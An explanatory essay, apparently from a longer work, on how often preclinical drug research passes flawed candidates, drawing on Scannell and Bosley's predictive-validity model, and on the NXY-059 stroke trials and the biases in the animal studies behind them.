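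Real examples of good drugs being rejected tend to be debatable. *Beyond the P Value* counts LEAP-002, a liver cancer trial, as a false negative. Patients who took lenvatinib plus pembrolizumab lived for a median of 21.2 months, against 19 months on lenvatinib alone. If adding pembrolizumab had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur about 2.3% of the time, and the trial's threshold for success was 1.9%. The combination may well work, but the gap could also be chance. Judging whether a molecule that failed in rats was wrongly rejected is even harder, because it has no human trial results.

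Genetic evidence gives an indirect clue to the preclinical sound pass rate. If preclinical tests can distinguish causal targets from others, targets with genetic support should pass more often. Minikel and colleagues found this for metabolic diseases, where programmes with genetic support were 1.38 times as likely to move from preclinical work into trials. Given a miss rate of 39%, the sound pass rate would be about 54% if genetic support identified causal targets perfectly. It doesn't, so the true gap between the two rates is probably wider. However, companies may push harder on programmes with genetic support, and Minikel and colleagues suggest that metabolic disease may have unusually good preclinical models.

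### Could half of all approved drugs be useless?

In the backward calculation, 19 of the 40 candidates that pass the trials have a non-causal target. Hingorani and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that a large proportion of clinical successes are false discoveries.

A more likely explanation is that 5% is too high an error rate for clinical testing as a whole. A drug normally has to pass Phase II and at least one Phase III trial. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing each and the results are independent, its chance of passing both is 0.25%. Burt and colleagues use 0.25% for Phase III alone because they assume two trials there. If the backward calculation uses 0.25%, about 2% of clinical successes are false, and the preclinical miss rate is 37%, almost the same as before.

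Low success rates in some diseases also suggest that the 5% figure is too high. If trials pass 5% of useless drugs, at least 5% of programmes should succeed, even if every drug is useless. In Chancellor's data, only 4.7% of cancer programmes and 4.5% of respiratory programmes succeed. Business decisions lower those rates, but even if the cancer rate would be 7% without them, a 5% error rate would mean that about 70% of approved cancer drugs are useless, which is hard to believe.

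The true error rate is probably above 0.25%, though, because trials can share a mistake and companies can run extra trials. *Regulators, Pivotal Clinical Trials, and Drug Regulation in the Age of COVID-19* notes that US law sets no minimum percentage of a drug's trials that must succeed, so a company could in theory keep running trials until it had two successes. About half the antidepressant trials that companies submitted to the FDA for 12 drugs between 1987 and 2004 were negative. With five trials instead of two, a useless drug's chance of getting two successes rises from one in 1,600 to about one in 170. In *A simulation study of the strength of evidence in the recommendation of medications*, some useless drugs with many small trials had two successes even though the evidence from all their trials together favoured no effect.

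An overall error rate of 1% would make about 9% of clinical successes false. That share seems more plausible than 2% or 47%, but nobody has measured it.

The estimates also depend on the assumption that trials pass 80% of sound drugs. Burt and colleagues' simulation puts this figure at about 40% for Phases II and III together. With that figure and an error rate of 0.25%, the share of candidates entering trials that are sound rises from 6.7% to 24%, because more of the failures are sound drugs. The preclinical miss rate falls only to 34%. The backward calculation therefore gives a fairly firm miss rate, but the flawed share could be anywhere from about 75% to 93%, depending on how often trials pass sound drugs.

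### Failures with the right target

The backward calculation assumes that a wrong target caused every clinical failure, but the true share is probably closer to two-thirds. Of 100 candidates entering trials, 90 fail, so wrong targets would account for about 60 of the failures. If the other 30 all had the right target, 60% of entrants would have a wrong target, and preclinical research would have passed 30% of wrong targets. If the other 30 also had wrong targets, it would have passed 38%. This is possible because a drug that proves toxic in Phase I is dropped before trials can show whether it works.

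A toxic drug aimed at the right target is also flawed. If we count every efficacy or safety failure as a flaw and use Harrison's breakdown to exclude programmes that stopped for other reasons, clinical success rises from 10% to about 13%, and the miss rate for flaws of all kinds is 38%.

A deeper problem with the calculation is that preclinical research may hardly test whether a drug has the right target. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder, 2016) describes an analysis of 142 projects at AstraZeneca. Projects that failed in preclinical work or Phase I failed mainly for safety reasons, while those that failed in Phases II and III commonly lacked efficacy. If other companies are similar, animal studies mostly reject toxic molecules, which may be about as common among drugs with the right target as among drugs with the wrong one.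 In that case the sound pass rate for targets would be close to the miss rate, as in the 40% row of the table. Preclinical research could then be quite good at catching toxic molecules and still add almost nothing to the odds that a drug will work.

If wrong targets were the only obstacle, the model predicts that drugs with genetically chosen targets would pass clinical trials about 80% of the time, more than seven times its rate for other drugs. Minikel and colleagues measured a 2.6-fold advantage. Their genetic evidence often points to the wrong gene, which would weaken the effect, but other causes of failure must account for much of the gap.

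### Where preclinical research begins

Because the miss rate follows the pass rate so closely, the 40% figure matters more than any other number in the calculation. Hingorani and colleagues cite Hay and colleagues as the source, whose paper is about clinical success rates. A 2016 review by Schuhmacher and colleagues gives two alternatives. In data from CMR International, which collects figures from drug companies, 66% of candidates go from a first dose in animal toxicity studies to a first dose in people. Paul and colleagues put success at 51% for discovery research and 69% for preclinical development, or 35% for the two together.

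| Where counting starts | Pass rate | Implied miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery research (Paul and colleagues) | 35% | 34% |
| Preclinical research (Hingorani and colleagues) | 40% | 39% |
| First toxicity dose in animals (CMR) | 66% | 65% |

The miss rates in the table leave Hingorani and colleagues' other assumptions unchanged. Measuring from an even earlier stage gives a much lower miss rate. According to *Managing risks in drug discovery*, more than 99% of discovery projects never lead to an approved product. If one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, fewer than one in ten projects can have reached trials, so the miss rate would be below 10%.

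These figures are compatible because each describes a different part of the work. The 65% applies to the last animal studies, which test molecules that chemists have already spent years improving. The figure below 10% covers everything from the first idea, but it makes the testing look stricter than it is. Many early projects end because nobody can find a suitable molecule or because the company changes its strategy, and neither is much evidence of whether the idea was right. A reasonable estimate of the miss rate is 35% to 40% for the work between choosing a target and the first human trial, and about two-thirds for the final animal studies alone.

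### Programmes that share a target

Both calculations treat candidates as independent, but companies often pursue the same target. Hingorani and colleagues found a median of two licensed drugs per target and a mean of four. They therefore halve the overall success rate, from 4% for compounds to 2% for targets. At 2%, it would take 114 independent programmes to have a 90% chance of at least one success:

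1 − 0.98^114 = 0.90

Real programmes can be far from independent, as Alzheimer's disease shows. Companies started 1,120 programmes against it between 1995 and 2014. If each had a 2% chance of success, about 22 would have succeeded, yet Hingorani and colleagues count only two classes of licensed drugs for dementia. Alzheimer's may be harder to treat than most diseases, but many of the programmes probably also relied on the same few ideas. If 50 companies each test a drug against the same wrong target and all 50 drugs pass in mice, the records will contain 50 misses caused by one mistake. An estimate based on thousands of programmes is therefore less certain than it would be if the programmes were independent.

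The backward calculation also assumes that passing animal tests doesn't make a flawed candidate more likely to pass a trial, which is doubtful if the tests and the trial are similar.

### Later counts of animal-tested treatments

In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (2024), Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues took a more direct approach, checking how far 367 treatments from 122 reviews had progressed. Among the 281 whose first animal study was more than ten years old, 50% had reached a human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval. One in ten of those that reached a human study was therefore approved, which matches the clinical success rate Hingorani and colleagues used.

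Assuming a preclinical pass rate of 50% gives a miss rate of about 49%. But for 31% of the treatments that reached people, the first published animal experiment came after the first human trial, so it can't have informed the decision to begin testing in people. Ineichen and colleagues also warn that their sample may overrepresent fields with some success, because they found treatments through reviews about translation from animals to people, and researchers may be more likely to write such reviews in those fields.

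The same paper reports 86% concordance between positive results in animals and in people. This figure is an average ratio, so it does not imply a miss rate of 14%. For each of 62 treatments, Ineichen and colleagues compared the share of human studies that were positive with the share of animal studies that were positive. If the human share was half the animal share for one treatment and twice the animal share for another, the two, weighted equally, would average out to perfect concordance, even though the animal studies predicted both results poorly. In the raw counts, 79% of animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of all clinical studies and 50% of randomised trials.

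Entwistle and colleagues followed drugs for acute injuries as far as regulatory approval. Of 83 drugs that entered human trials and had enough outcome data, only three (3.6%) won approval as new drugs for the injury that researchers had treated in animals. The margin of error runs from 1% to 10%, so the result is consistent with Hingorani and colleagues' estimate that 6.7% of candidates entering trials are sound. It doesn't confirm that estimate, because only 15 of the other 80 drugs had definitively failed. Most of the rest were approved for a different condition or still unapproved for lack of evidence. Among the 18 drugs with a clear outcome, 15 (83%) failed.

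## Why several tests in a row can add little: the Scannell and Bosley model

The estimates of the preclinical miss rate treat everything before the first human trial as one check, with errors independent of those in the trials. In practice, a candidate goes through many tests, some of which are very similar. Scannell and Bosley's 2016 model allows for this. In their model, miss rates depend on how closely each test's scores track a drug's real value to patients.

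### Scores and usefulness

Each candidate in the model has a true usefulness, a single number that combines benefit, safety and convenience. Before human trials, researchers can't see this number, only test scores such as how tightly a molecule binds to its target or how much it shrinks tumours in mice. Scannell and Bosley assume that usefulness and the test scores follow a joint normal distribution. Each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each pair has a fixed correlation.

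A test's predictive validity is the correlation between its scores and true usefulness across all candidates. A test with a validity of 1 ranks candidates perfectly, and one with a validity of 0 gives worthless scores. Each test has a pass mark, and a candidate must pass every test to get through. A separate mark on true usefulness divides sound candidates from flawed ones. Together, the marks and correlations determine the miss rate, the sound pass rate and the flawed share.

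If a candidate scores *y* standard deviations above average on a single test with validity *ρ*, its usefulness averages *ρy*, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *ρ*²). Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is sound, which means a sound candidate has a usefulness of at least 3.09. A laboratory keeps only the top one in 10,000 by test score, so the pass mark is 3.72. With a validity of 0.4, a candidate at the pass mark has an expected usefulness of 0.4 × 3.72 = 1.49, far below 3.09. Only about 5% of the candidates that pass are sound.

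### A better test or more candidates

If the laboratory tested ten times as many molecules and kept the top one in 100,000, the pass mark would rise to 4.26 and the expected usefulness at the mark to 1.71. Switching instead to a test with a validity of 0.5 would raise the expected usefulness to 1.86. The better test helps more because very high scores are so rare that testing ten times as many molecules raises the mark by only about half a standard deviation.

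The table gives the share of passing candidates that are sound, if one in 1,000 was sound at the start.

| Candidates kept | Validity 0.2 | Validity 0.4 | Validity 0.5 | Validity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 1.3% | 8% | 16% | 31% |

The 5% and 10% in the middle row come from *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (2022), by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, and the other figures follow from the same formula. Scannell and colleagues calculate that a laboratory with the 0.4 test would need to screen about 40 times as many candidates to do as well as one with the 0.5 test. In the top row, raising validity by 0.1 has the same effect as screening only about ten times as many candidates. In the bottom row, raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 has the same effect as screening more than a hundred times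 as many. With a validity of 0.2, extra screening achieves almost nothing.

These results apply when sound candidates are rare, below about 10% of the total, so they matter more for laboratory and animal work than for human trials. Scannell and Bosley usually got similar results with other distributions. A more serious problem is that one correlation may not describe a test across its whole range. An assay might separate hopeless molecules from passable ones quite well but rank the best few almost at random. The model's most striking figures depend on those few, and nobody has the data to check them.

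### Shared blind spots

Suppose two tests each pass 40% of flawed candidates. If their mistakes are independent, the second test passes 40% of the flawed candidates that passed the first, so 16% pass both. If both tests miss the same candidates, all 40% pass both and the second test catches nothing new. With five such tests, 1% of flawed candidates would pass them all if the mistakes were independent, and 40% would if every test missed the same candidates. If flawed candidates' scores on two tests are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, 24% pass both. With a correlation of 0.8, 30% do.

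Doctors face the same problem when they combine diagnostic tests, and researchers have measured how much those tests' errors overlap. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) analyses nine antibody tests given to people with confirmed Covid-19. An infected person who tests negative corresponds to a flawed drug that passes. For an average pair of tests, an infected person who was positive on one was about 40% more likely than other infected people to be positive on the second. If each test misses 40% of infected people, which is within the range for these nine, independent errors would leave 16% undetected by both, but the measured overlap implies about 31%.

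*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* says it is reasonable to assume two tests are independent only if they rely on different biology. Even then, their errors can overlap. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* notes that people with more tuberculosis bacteria in their sputum also tend to have more lung damage and stronger immune responses, so tests for quite different signs of the disease can all miss the same mild cases.

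A second check can even raise the share of flawed candidates. If a first check passes 80% of 50 sound candidates and 40% of 950 flawed ones, 40 sound and 380 flawed candidates remain, so 90% are flawed. A second check with the same blind spots would pass all 380 flawed candidates, and if it also rejected a fifth of the sound ones, 32 of those would remain and the flawed share would rise to 92%. Scannell and Bosley found this effect in their model when the second test's results correlated strongly with the first's but only weakly with the drugs' usefulness.

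Agreement between a cell assay and an animal model is weak evidence that either predicts what happens in patients. Two tests that each have a validity of 0.9 must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other, but two tests can also have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with usefulness in patients. For decades, cancer researchers tested drugs on fast-growing tumour cells in a dish and then on fast-growing tumour cells grafted into mice. A drug that kills rapidly dividing cells will tend to do well in both. The mouse result shows that the drug reaches the tumour in a living body, but it adds little evidence about whether the drug would work against a slow-growing tumour in a patient.

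Scannell and Bosley also compared one good test with several weaker ones. In these runs, one candidate in ten was sound, each test passed the top tenth, and the tests were as closely correlated with each other as with usefulness. A single test with a validity of 0.9 yielded one sound candidate per 14 screened, compared with one per 33 for two tests at 0.7, one per 70 for three at 0.6, and one per 739 for four at 0.3. Candidates that passed the series of two or three tests were more often flawed than those that passed the single test, and about half of those that passed all four tests were flawed.

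Tests are much more useful together when they have different blind spots. All the harmful drugs in Emulate's liver-chip study had already passed animal testing. Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022) found in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* that the chip caught 13 of the 15 they tested on cells from two donors. If the chip had the same blind spots as the animal tests, it should have missed most of them.

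The chip's overlap with another laboratory test, which uses small balls of cultured liver cells called spheroids, is harder to judge. In a first analysis, spheroids missed all three drugs that the chip missed. But two of the three came from a group that spheroids were already known to predict poorly. The third, levofloxacin, injures the liver in fewer than one person in a million, so passing it may have been correct.

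Few candidates do well on several independent tests, so a laboratory that combines such tests has to start with many more molecules. It will also reject more good ones.

### Where to set the pass mark

A stricter pass mark rejects more flawed candidates but also more sound ones. The table shows this trade-off for a million candidates, 1,000 of them sound, and a test with a validity of 0.5.

| Candidates kept | Number that pass | Sound ones that pass | Sound ones discarded | Flawed share |
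|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 230 | 770 | 98% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 | 947 | 95% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 990 | 90% |

The strictest pass mark gives the lowest share of flawed drugs among those that pass, but it rejects 99% of the good drugs. In a talk also called *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell warned that a company with a poor model and a high screening rate can be fairly sure it is rejecting nearly all the good drugs.

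The right cutoff depends on the cost of the next test. Loosening it from the top 1,000 candidates to the top 10,000 sends 9,000 more to the next stage and saves 177 sound ones, or one for every 51 extra tests. Each sound candidate saved costs about $51,000 if the next test costs $1,000, which is cheap for a possible medicine, but about $51 million if the next stage is a $1 million animal programme. A cheap early check can therefore reasonably let through many flawed candidates, provided that a later check can catch them. If the later check misses the same flaws, the company learns little from the 9,000 extra tests it pays for.

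The calculation is different for safety tests, because letting a harmful drug through can injure people. Ewart and colleagues divided the lowest concentration that damaged the chip by the peak concentration in patients' blood, and failed any drug whose ratio fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 50, the chip caught 12 of the 15 harmful drugs. They then corrected for the part of each drug that binds to proteins and so has no effect, and raised the threshold to 375. This brought the number caught to 13, which is the source of the 87% figure.

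They chose 375 because it caught the most harmful drugs without failing any safe ones, but only three of the drugs tested on both donors' cells were safe. A test that wrongly failed 40% of safe drugs would pass all three about one time in five. The study is good evidence that the chip detects harm that animal tests miss, but it can't show how many safe drugs the stricter mark would wrongly fail.

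### Stomach acid, hepatitis C and cancer

Validity varies enormously between fields. Laboratory models of stomach acid secretion led to two classes of safe and effective ulcer drugs. Scannell and colleagues cite Shih and colleagues' analysis of about 10,000 drugs, in which every proton pump inhibitor for duodenal ulcers succeeded and every ACAT inhibitor for atherosclerosis, the clogging of the arteries, failed. These success rates somewhat exaggerate the difference in validity, because once the first drug in a class works in patients, companies that copy its mechanism no longer rely on the laboratory model alone.

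Hepatitis C is an example of how a new test can help drug development. Scientists isolated the virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells, so they had no practical way to screen drugs against it. A decade later, researchers built replicons, shortened versions of the viral genome that copy themselves inside cultured liver cells. Some carry an added gene that makes the cells glow, so researchers can measure how much copying is happening. Replicons are less realistic than the whole virus because they lack the genes for its outer structure, but they keep the copying machinery that the drugs target, and they give consistent results. Companies used them to develop the first wave of drugs that act directly on the virus, which replaced a long and often unsuccessful treatment with a quick cure.

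Cancer cell lines have a much poorer record. The US National Cancer Institute began screening compounds on two mouse leukaemias in 1955 and on 60 human cell lines in 1985. These cells multiply quickly, as do some blood cancers, which double in mass every one to four days, but some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. The drugs found through this screening cured many childhood leukaemias and testicular cancers but did little for most patients with advanced disease.

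Newer drugs aimed at cancer-driving genes had a similar limitation. Cell lines are genetically uniform, while most advanced tumours contain several populations of cells with different mutations, and some of these populations resist treatment. Scannell and colleagues report that by 2018 only about 5% of US patients with advanced cancer could expect to benefit from these drugs.

So cancer cell lines are fairly good tests for cancers that resemble them, even if they are poor tests for others. Scannell and colleagues call the conditions under which a test predicts well its *domains of validity*. They borrow the term from physics, where Newton's laws work for a jumping flea but not for an electron.

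Validity can also fall within one field. In the early 1930s the German scientist Gerhard Domagk found the first widely useful antibacterial drug by testing at most a few hundred dyes on infected mice. A test on bacteria in a dish would have rejected an early version of the drug, which had no effect until the body converted it into its active form. From 1995 GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 screens of up to 500,000 compounds each against isolated bacterial proteins, and found no broad-spectrum drug worth taking into trials. Many compounds that stuck to an isolated protein could not get into a living bacterium.

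The model can reproduce this result. Suppose again that one compound in 1,000 is good. A compound that scores in the top 1 in 200 on a test with a validity of 0.8 has about an 11% chance of being good. One that scores in the top 1 in 10 million on a test with a validity of 0.2 has about a 2% chance. Those validities are guesses, and the comparison isn't entirely fair, because GlaxoSmithKline wanted drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria, which are harder to find, and its compound collection was better suited to other diseases. Scannell and colleagues reply that companies found plenty of broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and 1960s with tests much like Domagk's.

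The preclinical miss rate of 35% to 40% is an average over fields as different as these. It is a reasonable starting guess when nothing is known about a test. For a particular test, it matters far more whether the test reproduces the features that decide success in patients, which an average can't show. Applying the figure outside medicine calls for even more caution.

### Did worse tests make drugs more expensive?

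Scannell and Bosley built their model to explain why drug research became less productive even as many of its tools improved greatly. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years, a fall of roughly a hundredfold. Scannell named the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law of ever cheaper computing. Yet by the end of the 1990s, chemists using automated methods could make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year as in the early 1980s.

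Scannell and Bosley's explanation is that once a model that predicts well has yielded good drugs, and those drugs have become cheap generics, companies have little reason to look for more. Research then moves to diseases whose models predict badly, and scientists keep using those models for decades because the diseases remain uncured. In their view, companies made things worse by adopting fast tests on isolated proteins, whose validity was harder to measure than their speed.

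Stricter rules for human testing may have added to the problem. According to the trade publication Drug Target Review, Scannell believes that researchers in the 1950s to 1970s could move quickly to trials in people, the most valid model available. Every major class of antidepressant came from giving compounds to patients and watching what happened.

The usual rival explanation is that scientists have already found the easy drugs. Scannell and Bosley object that its supporters seldom say what made those drugs easy, and often judge how hard a drug is to find by how much it costs to find, which is circular. But their own account is open to the same charge, because nobody measured the validity of models in 1960 or 2010, and the main evidence that validity fell is the decline that its fall is supposed to explain. Their account is also nearly a version of the rival theory, in which the easy drugs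 are those for diseases with good models.

The size of the decline is a bigger difficulty. Ewart and colleagues put the cost of failed projects at about 75% of research spending. Avoiding all of it would cut the cost of a new drug to a quarter of what it is now, which is still about 25 times the cost in 1950. Better models might save money in other ways, such as by finding stronger drugs that need smaller trials, but falling validity probably explains only part of the trend. Scannell says that regulation has changed massively, and he considers competition from cheap older drugs the primary problem. Filipova and colleagues also list market structure, economic conditions and legislation among the influences on drug development over six decades.

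The upturn in approvals since about 2010 fits the theory somewhat better. Scannell and Bosley attribute it to drugs for certain cancers and rare diseases with simple genetic causes, because researchers can model these diseases more faithfully.

### Measuring validity

Validity, like the miss rate, is hard to measure because patients never receive the drugs that failed the test. The drugs that passed all have high scores, and a correlation calculated over that narrow range is usually lower than it would be across all the drugs tested.

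The samples are also too small. To reliably distinguish a validity of 0.5 from one of 0.6, researchers would need about 750 drugs for each test, if they used separate sets. Scannell estimates that there are only about 1,500 approved drug compounds for all diseases combined. *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders* notes that in fields where patients have only a few weakly effective drugs, those drugs can hardly be used to judge an animal model.

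Toxicology is the easiest place to start because every drug goes through safety tests, whatever disease it treats. Ewart and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.78 between the chip's results and a scale of how badly each drug injures the human liver. With 18 drugs, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9, and the predictions of Scannell and Bosley's model differ enormously across that range. Most of the study's team worked for Emulate, which sells the chip, and Scannell was a co-author.

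Scannell and colleagues argue that even a rough estimate of validity is worthwhile because small differences in it matter so much. They value a 0.1 gain in validity at tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars per drug entering Phase I. Scannell has a commercial interest, as he sells consulting services to firms that market such models, and the dollar figures depend on the same untested assumptions as the rest of the model.

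The suggested first step is for experts to list what a good model of a disease should reproduce, then score the existing models against that list. For Alzheimer's disease, Scannell and colleagues estimate that this would take several weeks, plus a week or two for each rodent model. Few companies seem to do anything similar. Scannell and colleagues cite a review of 28 dossiers prepared for doctors running Phase I trials, in which fewer than a third of the dossiers gave any reason for the choice of animal model and none compared it with the alternatives.

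## NXY-059 and the stroke drugs that worked in animals

For stroke, researchers have scored the animal models and also compared hundreds of animal results with what happened to patients. In an ischaemic stroke, a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain, and the tissue there dies. Researchers usually imitate this by blocking a brain artery in a rat or mouse. They then give the animal a drug and measure the volume of the infarct, the dead tissue. Many of the drugs are neuroprotectants, which are meant to keep brain cells alive while they are short of blood.

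### A catalogue of 1,026 treatments

In *1,026 Experimental Treatments in Acute Stroke*, O'Collins, Macleod and colleagues (2006) searched about 3,500 papers from 1957 to 2003 for anything that researchers had tried against stroke, including aged garlic and pit viper venom. Researchers had tested 912 of the 1,026 treatments only in the laboratory, 97 in both animals and patients, and 17 only in patients. Treated animals did significantly better than untreated ones in 62% of the experiments that blocked a single artery, and worse in 4%.

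Counts of the successes differ. In *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?*, van der Worp, Howells and colleagues (2010) say that about 500 treatments had improved outcomes in animals, but only aspirin and alteplase, a clot-dissolving drug that must be given very early, had proved effective in patients. Macleod (2015), in *Prof Benchie and Dr Athena*, gives 374 treatments with some benefit in animals and counts only alteplase as a success. The 374 may be an estimate, since it matches 62% of the 603 treatments tested in single-artery models. Both successful drugs act on blood clotting, so neither is a neuroprotectant in the usual sense.

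Only 114 of the treatments ever reached stroke patients, so these figures don't mean that hundreds failed in patients. O'Collins and colleagues counted any trial in people, however weak. Animal results had little influence on which treatments were tested in patients. For 51% of the 114, the first report of use in patients came before the first report from a single-artery model. The treatments that reached patients had reduced infarcts in animals by an average of 31%, compared with 24% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the failures are therefore evidence against the way researchers chose treatments rather than against the animal models.

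The catalogue allows a rough estimate of the miss rate. If nearly all stroke treatments are flawed, the miss rate is close to the pass rate, as in the backward calculation. About 62% of treatments pass if the only requirement is some benefit in a single-artery model, which is close to the two-thirds estimated earlier for the final animal studies. But the estimate assumes that the hundreds of treatments nobody tried in patients would have failed, and it uses a very low pass mark, much lower than the one NXY-059 met.

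### NXY-059 in animals and patients

NXY-059 traps free radicals, reactive molecules that damage brain tissue after a stroke. AstraZeneca had unusually broad animal evidence for the drug when it began trials in people. In 1999, the Stroke Therapy Academic Industry Roundtable (STAIR), a group of academic and company scientists, had recommended what researchers should show in animals before testing a stroke drug in people. For example, the drug should work in more than one laboratory and species, in both sexes, and after both temporary and permanent blockages, and it should improve behaviour as well as shrink the areas of dead brain tissue. O'Collins and colleagues turned the recommendations into a ten-point scale. Of the 114 treatments that had reached patients, only four scored ten, including NXY-059.

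Macleod, van der Worp and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia*, found 11 publications on the drug, covering mice, rats, rabbits and marmoset monkeys. Nine publications reported infarct size, in 408 animals altogether, and the average reduction was 43%. AstraZeneca decided to start Phase III based on lasting improvements in the marmosets' behaviour.

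The first Phase III trial, SAINT I, enrolled about 1,700 patients. They began a 72-hour infusion of either NXY-059 or a placebo within six hours of a stroke. After 90 days, the patients given NXY-059 were less disabled, by a small but statistically significant margin. Among patients who also received alteplase, those on NXY-059 had fewer brain haemorrhages.

*NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (Shuaib, Lees and colleagues, 2007) then reported SAINT II, which repeated the test in 3,306 patients and found no effect on disability or haemorrhage. *NXY-059 for the Treatment of Acute Stroke* (Diener, Lees and colleagues, 2008) combined the two trials. Among 4,894 patients, the odds of a better outcome were 1.02 times as high with the drug as with the placebo (margin of error 0.92 to 1.13). Death rates were 16.7% with the drug and 16.5% without it. The dose was probably not too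 low, because 96% of the treated patients whose blood was measured had drug concentrations well above those that had protected animals.

Diener and colleagues conclude that the SAINT I result was probably due to chance. Companies had tested so many stroke drugs that a useless one was bound to look effective in a single trial eventually. The second trial found no benefit. Under the FDA's new one-trial policy, SAINT I and some of the best animal evidence in the field might have been enough for approval, though the FDA could still have asked for more because the benefit was so small.

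### How much the animal studies exaggerated

The STAIR recommendations also call for random assignment and blinding, which the ten-point scale left out. Together, the NXY-059 studies met every recommendation, but only one publication met all the recommendations on study quality. Of the nine publications that measured infarcts, three reported assigning animals to treatment at random, and five reported that the person who blocked the artery did not know which animals would get the drug.

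These precautions matter because a researcher who knows that an animal will get the drug may unintentionally block its artery less completely, making the stroke milder. The table compares infarct reductions in NXY-059 studies with and without each feature. The last column gives the average gap for many stroke treatments, from *Empirical Evidence of Bias in the Design of Experimental Stroke Studies* (Crossley, Sena and colleagues, 2008), which combined 13 reviews covering 15,635 animals.

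| Feature of the study | NXY-059, with feature | NXY-059, without feature | Average gap, many treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 20% | 53% | 7 points (could be chance) |
| Blinded surgery | 25% | 54% | 13 points |
| Animals with high blood pressure | 18% | 48% | 12 points (includes old and diabetic animals) |

Blinding the person who measured the infarcts made no clear difference in either analysis, perhaps because the measurement is partly automated.

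The NXY-059 gaps are much larger than the averages, but they come from only nine publications. The more careful studies also tended to take several precautions at once, so the gaps overlap and can't be added together. The averages are a better guide to the size of each bias, but they are uncertain too. The margin of error for blinded surgery runs from almost nothing to 26 points. Most stroke treatments reduced infarcts by 30% to 40%, so a bias of 12 or 13 points is about a third of the apparent benefit.

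Leaving studies unpublished adds to the exaggeration. Sena, van der Worp and colleagues (2010), in *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies Leads to Major Overstatement*, examined 1,359 experiments on 16 stroke treatments. Only 2% of the publications reported no significant effect on any outcome. The results of imprecise experiments should scatter about evenly above and below the true effect, but many of the low results were missing. Sena and colleagues used this imbalance to estimate that 214 experiments had gone unpublished, about one for every six published. Including the estimated results of those experiments cut the average infarct reduction from 31% to 24%.

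The method detected no missing NXY-059 experiments, but it works poorly with so few publications. A separate review found four unpublished experiments on the drug, two of which showed no effect.

Selective reporting within published papers probably matters as well. According to Macleod, a typical animal stroke study has about a 30% chance of detecting a real effect. If that is right, only about 30% of experiments should have been positive even if every treatment worked, but 62% of those in O'Collins and colleagues' catalogue were. The 30% depends on how large the real effects are, so the comparison is rough. But Macleod also cites an analysis of 4,445 animal experiments on neurological diseases, which found 1,719 significant results where about 919 were expected. Researchers who measure several outcomes and report the best one would produce such an excess.

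Stroke research is not unusually careless. In reviews listed by Van der Worp and colleagues, 36% of publications on animal stroke studies reported random assignment, compared with 12% for Parkinson's disease and 2% for multiple sclerosis. Similar biases may be just as large in fields where nobody has measured them.

### Would better animal studies have stopped NXY-059?

Correcting for bias in the animal studies would probably not have shown that NXY-059 would fail in patients, although it would have lowered expectations. Even in the randomised studies, NXY-059 reduced infarcts by 20%, close to the 22.5% that alteplase, which does help patients, averaged across all its animal studies in Sena and colleagues' data. Ranking the 16 treatments by infarct reduction would have put NXY-059 second and alteplase fourteenth. Some of the alteplase experiments may have used ineffective doses or started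 treatment too late, which would lower its average.

The rest of the explanation must lie in differences between the animals' strokes and the patients'. Laboratory animals are usually young and healthy, while stroke patients are mostly old and often have other illnesses. In SAINT II, 77% of patients had a history of high blood pressure, compared with 7% of the animals in the NXY-059 studies. Most animal studies also measure the infarct after one to three days, whereas trials measure disability after three months. Infarct size is at best a moderate guide to how disabled a patient will be.

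Timing is the most popular explanation. Van der Worp and colleagues describe a review of five other neuroprotectants, in which animals received the drug a median of 10 minutes after the artery was blocked. Hardly any patient could be treated that fast. The animal studies of NXY-059 were more realistic, with a median delay of 145 minutes, compared with an average of 228 minutes for patients in SAINT II. In rabbits the benefit disappeared if treatment began three hours or more after the blockage, but marmosets benefited even when it began after four hours.

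Diener and colleagues found that patients treated before four hours did no differently on the drug from those treated later, which suggests that delay wasn't the main problem. Only about 22% of patients started treatment within three hours, so the trials can't rule out a benefit from very early use. But a drug that worked only then would be of limited use, because few patients reach hospital and get a brain scan in time.

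Tirilazad, an earlier free-radical scavenger, had already failed in a similar way. According to *Quest for Quality in Translational Stroke Research*, it reduced infarcts by 29% in studies of 544 animals. Researchers stopped a trial of 556 patients when the drug seemed ineffective, and a review of six trials later found that it made outcomes worse. If rodent strokes exaggerate the benefit of trapping free radicals, scavengers will keep passing the same tests, however many species and laboratories they include.

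Trials of drugs that work in other ways have also disappointed. *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era* describes a trial of 2,298 patients in which those given citicoline recovered about as well as those given a placebo. Researchers stopped a trial of the blood protein albumin after 841 patients, when 44% of each group had reached the main outcome and fluid in the lungs was much more common with albumin. According to *Key design elements of successful acute ischemic stroke treatment trials*, trials of nerinetide in patients having clots removed from their arteries and of uric acid given alongside alteplase both missed their main goals. Each drug showed hints of benefit in some patients or on secondary measures, but the same review reports that no later stroke trial has confirmed such a hint.

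### Why 5% approval is not a miss rate

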